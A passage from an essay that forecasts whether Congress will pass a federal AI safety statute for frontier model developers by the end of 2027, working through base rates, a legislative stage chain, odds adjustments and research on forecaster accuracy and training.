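The question resolves yes if, between December 6, 2026, and December 31, 2027, a federal statute becomes law that meets two conditions:

- It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for severe risks, follow a published safety framework or undergo an outside audit.
- A developer that breaks the duty can face a penalty, a court order or a government order to stop.

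Executive orders, agency rules under older laws, and conditions in federal contracts don't count. The duties need not be in force by the deadline or resemble anything companies have pledged, and the text can be part of a larger bill.

Under these rules, a federal copy of California's SB 53 would resolve the question yes, because it would make large developers follow their own frameworks. A law that only required incident reports would resolve it no. Congress might well settle for something like that, so a forecaster could correctly predict the compromise and still get the question wrong. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that any AI bill will have to survive a veto and sees an opening for light-touch rules.

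### A yearly rate from past pledges

The hazard rate is the number of enactments divided by the case-years at risk, the total time the pledges spent without a law. For the eleven non-AI pledges described earlier, that is 8 ÷ 126.3, or 0.063 a year.

To turn this rate into a probability, divide the window into many short periods. In each, the chance of a law is the rate times the length of the period. Multiplying together the chances that nothing happens in each period gives a number that approaches exp(−rate × years), so

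P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

The window lasts 391 days, or 1.07 years, so the probability is 1 − exp(−0.063 × 1.07), or about 7%. If the window ran until the next Congress ends on January 3, 2029, the probability would be about 12%.

| Pledges counted | Laws | Case-years | Rate per year | Law before January 1, 2028 | Law before January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 8 | 126 | 6.3% | 7% (3–13%) | 12% (6–23%) |
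| The six that needed an act of Congress | 3 | 92 | 3.3% | 3% (1–10%) | 7% (1–18%) |
| All eleven, plus ten invented pledges that each went 15 years without a law | 8 | 276 | 2.9% | 3% (1–6%) | 6% (3–11%) |

The brackets show 95% intervals, which indicate how much the rate could vary by chance if laws arrived at random. Of the six pledges in the second row, those on microbeads, emergency braking and chemical plants led to laws, while those on online privacy, DNA screening and game ratings did not. These six are closer to the question than the European cases, but three laws are very few to calculate a rate from.

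These figures illustrate the method and are not a measured base rate, because the eleven cases were hand-picked and the intervals don't account for that. The last row shows that finding forgotten pledges could easily halve the rate. The breast-milk code's rates for any legal measure are similar, at about 2.5% to 8% a year, although governments had already endorsed that code.

### A chain of stages

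The second method follows a bill. It has to reach the House floor, pass the House, pass the Senate, and become law in time, which includes both chambers agreeing on one text and the president signing it. (A bill could also start in the Senate, but the arithmetic would be similar.)

The general rates for bills are a poor guide here because so much depends on the White House. The table's 20% chance that the White House will want a frontier safety law in 2027 is a judgment, as are the other percentages.

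| Stage | White House wants a law | White House does not | Weighted average | Chance given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A qualifying bill reaches the House floor | 80% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| The House passes it | 90% | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| The Senate passes it | 50% | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| It becomes law before 2028 | 80% | 10% | 24% | 58% |
| **All four** | **29%** | **0.4%** | **2%** | **6%** |

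Someone who judged each stage separately would multiply the weighted averages. The product starts at 56% and falls to 46% once the House vote is included, 8% with the Senate vote and 2% at the end. The whole chain looks almost hopeless even though every stage but one looks possible or likely.

That 2% is too low by a factor of three because the stages are linked. If a bill passes the Senate, the most likely reason is that the White House wanted it. By then, the chance that the White House is in favor would have risen from 20% to 69%, so the bill's chance of becoming law in time would be 58% instead of 24%. The last column makes this correction at every stage, and multiplying its entries gives the true 6%.

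The result depends mostly on the 20% chance that the White House will want a law. If that chance is 10%, the result falls to 3%, and if it is 40%, the result rises to 12%. A forecaster would therefore learn more from studying the president's position than from refining the chance of a House vote.

A chain also gives too low a probability if it follows only one bill. Three strong texts were circulating in December 2026, and Congress could put a shorter one into the annual defense bill. Suppose the SAFE AI Act has a 2% chance of being the first qualifying text to become law, the other two texts have 2% between them, and an addition to a larger bill has 2%. Only one text can be first, so these chances add up to 6%, and a chain that followed only the SAFE AI Act would miss two-thirds of that total.

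Listing more routes can cause the opposite error. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America. It must be at least as likely as such a flood caused by an earthquake breaking a dam, but people can easily judge the second more probable because it is a better story. Tetlock also warns that people who imagine many scenarios can give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A forecaster who listed ten ways for Congress to pass an AI law and gave each a plausible-sounding 5% would reach a total of 50%. Comparing such totals with the hazard rate is a useful check.

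Some evidence suggests that breaking a forecast into parts helps. In an experiment described in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants made a direct forecast, worked through its parts, and could then revise it. Most (69%) did not revise, but those who did improved their Brier scores by 0.05 on average. Because participants chose whether to revise, the exercise might not help everyone that much.

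### Adjusting for the present case

Adjustments are easier to make in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A starting point of 5%, which lies between the first two rates in the table, gives odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a factor for each way the present case differs from the average past one.

The main reason to raise the probability is that Democrats, who wrote most of the strict bills, will control both chambers of Congress from January. That might double the odds. But the president is the main reason to lower it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. A bill will still need 60 senators and then his signature, which might halve the odds again.

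There are a few signs that Republicans could come to support a bill. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration is already doing. In an op-ed in their newsletter, Representative Nathaniel Moran urges fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards before the 2028 election. But one op-ed is weak evidence that a bill would get the votes it needs.

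Industry support justifies raising the estimate slightly, perhaps by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to keep people in control of AI, according to the same newsletter. The increase is small because companies can support standards without supporting a particular statute, and DNA manufacturers' support for mandatory screening has not yet led to one.

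State laws could raise or lower the probability of a federal law. They helped the federal microbead ban pass because it replaced them, and they have held up a federal privacy law because it would replace them too. The December AI texts would leave stronger state laws in place. That avoids a fight with the states but removes much of what companies would gain from a federal law, so a factor of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged, seems reasonable.

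Recent incidents might raise the estimate by half. Drawing on Semafor's reporting, LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill in September 2026, in large part because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. Thune was then the Senate majority leader, so the effort carried more weight than one by backbenchers would have.

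Multiplied together, the factors are 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.8, which raises the odds to 0.095, a probability of about 9%. But the incidents are part of the reason the new Congress is interested, so including a factor for each partly double-counts the incidents. Without the factor for incidents, the probability is 6%, and it drops to 3% if the threat of a veto cuts the odds to a quarter instead of a half.

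### Sessions and crises

The hazard formula assumes that a law is equally likely to pass in any week, but members of Congress tend to settle things when a deadline forces them to. The three federal laws in the sample passed in October 2006, December 2015 and November 2021, all in the last quarter of a year, though three cases prove little and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May. If a question covering a calendar year closed on September 30 instead of December 31, it would miss this busy period, losing a quarter of the time and perhaps half of the chance.

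Bills are also more likely to pass around crises. Five days after LaCasse's article, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The yearly rate of 6% implied a chance of about 0.1% for that week, which was surely too low at the time. But the elections were only seven weeks away, and no bill passed. The same alarm in February of a year without elections would have given senators much more time to act.

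A forecaster can handle this by estimating the chance of a law with and without a major incident. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an incident in the window serious enough to change senators' votes, and a law has a 35% chance of passing in time with such an incident and a 4% chance without one. The total probability is 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.85 × 0.04, or about 9%. Most of that comes from the case with an incident, even though an incident is unlikely. If one happens, the forecaster should raise the forecast to 35% within days.

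Even 35% may be too high for such a short period. After the September 11 attacks, Congress took five years to authorize security rules for chemical plants, even though a bill was before the Senate within months.

### The answer as a range

These estimates support a range of about 4% to 12% for a law before January 1, 2028. The hazard rate gives 3% to 7%, the chain of stages 3% to 12%, and the adjusted odds 3% to 9%. A probability below 4% seems too confident while three serious texts are circulating and control of Congress is changing. A probability much above 12% would require evidence that the president is ready to sign.

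A reasonable range for the probability of a law before January 3, 2029 is 8% to 25%. The longer window includes a second year-end session, and bills introduced in 2027 carry over into 2028. If the extra year raises the chance that the White House comes to want a law from 20% to 25%, and the chance of passing one in that case from 29% to 50%, the result is 12.5%, plus a little for a law passed against the White House's wishes. The upper end allows for a serious incident. It also matches the 25% that Metaculus forecasters gave in October 2025 to mandatory federal safety checks by about the same date, although their question also counted measures other than statutes.

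Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The same person chooses the percentages in the chain and the factors for the odds, usually after seeing the base rate, and can adjust them toward it without noticing. Agreement would be stronger evidence if two people each used a different method and compared answers afterward.

Crowds have not forecast AI questions accurately enough to justify a much narrower range. Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on topics ranging from technical progress to legislation, and found that its crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

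### How the forecast should fall

As 2027 goes on without a law, the forecast should fall even if nobody learns anything new, because less time remains. The table starts from 8%, the middle of the range, and applies if no law has passed. The last column splits the chance equally among four periods: before July, July to September, October to November, and December.

| Date | Steady rate | Half the chance in the last quarter |
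|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| July 1, 2027 | 4% | 6% |
| October 1, 2027 | 2% | 4% |
| December 1, 2027 | 0.7% | 2% |

A forecaster who still says 8% in October has in effect raised the forecast, because the same probability now covers only three months. That may be right if a bill has advanced, but it shouldn't happen just because the forecaster failed to update the number.

A lack of progress in Congress is also evidence. Suppose the chance that no bill has reached the House floor by July is 40% if the White House wants a law and 70% if it does not. If no bill has reached the floor by then, the probability that the White House wants a law falls from 20% to 12.5%. The forecast should therefore fall faster than the table shows.

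The stage chain shows how much to raise the forecast as a bill advances. The probability starts at 6% and rises to 11% when a bill reaches the House floor, 13% when the House passes it and 58% when the Senate does. House passage will make headlines but should raise the forecast far less than Senate passage, because a Democratic House would probably pass a bill whatever the president thought.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, and that no other single behavior predicted accuracy as well. They also found that rounding the best forecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made those forecasts less accurate. On a question like this one, such rounding would turn both 6% and 14% into 10%.

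### Forecasters who ignore the window

In early 2012 the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested whether forecasters take the length of a window into account. She asked some of them how likely Syria's Assad regime was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question for six months. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

If the rate is steady, a 40% chance over three months implies a 64% chance over six (1 − 0.6²), but regular forecasters raised their answer by only one point. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months, which implies 28% for six, and their six-month answer was close to that. The regime was still in power after six months.

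This example is extreme. In Mellers's other tests, regular forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer windows, but not high enough. Tetlock connects this mistake to the one about floods and dams. In both cases, people replace a hard question about probability with an easier one, such as how strong the regime looks or how good the story is. For AI laws, the easier question is whether Congress seems ready to act, which has the same answer whether the window ends in 2028 or 2029. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down their forecasts for both dates together.

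More recent evidence suggests that people overestimate the chance that something will happen by a deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared two kinds of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They classified 775 as resolving at a scheduled time, like questions about elections, and 798 as able to resolve yes at any moment before a deadline, like questions about laws. They studied the 202 forecasters who had answered enough of both kinds.

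When these forecasters gave events a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled events happened, but only 17.1% of the events with a deadline did. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts made by the same person and balanced the topics.

Their explanation is impatience. A forecaster who says yes to a deadline question can be proved right early, while one who says no has to wait until the end. If an early reward is worth 1 + r times a late one, and the event can only happen early, the best forecast to report for an event with true probability p is

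(p + pr) / (1 + pr)

This is higher than p whenever r is above zero. But turning an honest 17% into 25% takes an r of about 0.6, meaning that an early reward is worth 60% more than a late one. That seems like a lot when the typical forecast was made about four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann also note that forecasts are too low when the question asks whether something will *not* happen, which they consider hard to explain by a mental bias. However, people who expect change to come sooner than it does would make both errors.

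Either way, the forecaster should lower a probability reached by intuition. The line Hoga and Lehmann fitted implies that events given 10% on such questions happen about 5% of the time, although a straight line is least reliable near zero. Applying the same correction to a figure already built from a base rate would probably lower it too far.

### Does training help?

The best evidence that habits such as using base rates improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues) covers the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four.

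The project randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
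|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use the 0-to-2 scale, so a drop from 0.42 to 0.38 equals a drop from 0.21 to 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale. The gains were modest but took few resources to achieve, and they appeared every year. In the first year, another 113 people learned to think through scenarios instead and improved by 11%. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the results are weak evidence about casual forecasters.

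In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles behind each forecast. Those who ticked comparison classes scored clearly better, and none of the other nine principles was significantly linked to greater accuracy in the main analysis. This is only a correlation. People may use comparison classes mostly when good ones are easy to find, which is not the case for AI laws.

A later tournament replicated these results. Researchers randomly assigned people to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that the trained group did better by 0.56 standard deviations, so the average trained forecaster beat about 71% of the control group. This difference is within the range of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations from the Good Judgment experiments. Animated lessons worked better than static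 ones.

The evidence that training helps beginners is weaker. Among people new to the Good Judgment tournaments, Chang and colleagues found gains of 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years, none of them statistically significant. Training may help only after forecasters have had some practice.

A long explanation is a poor reason to trust one forecast of an AI law over another. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyzed data from the same tournaments and found that human readers gave longer explanations higher ratings, though length had almost no relation to accuracy. Forecasters' past accuracy was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.70 between one season and the next.
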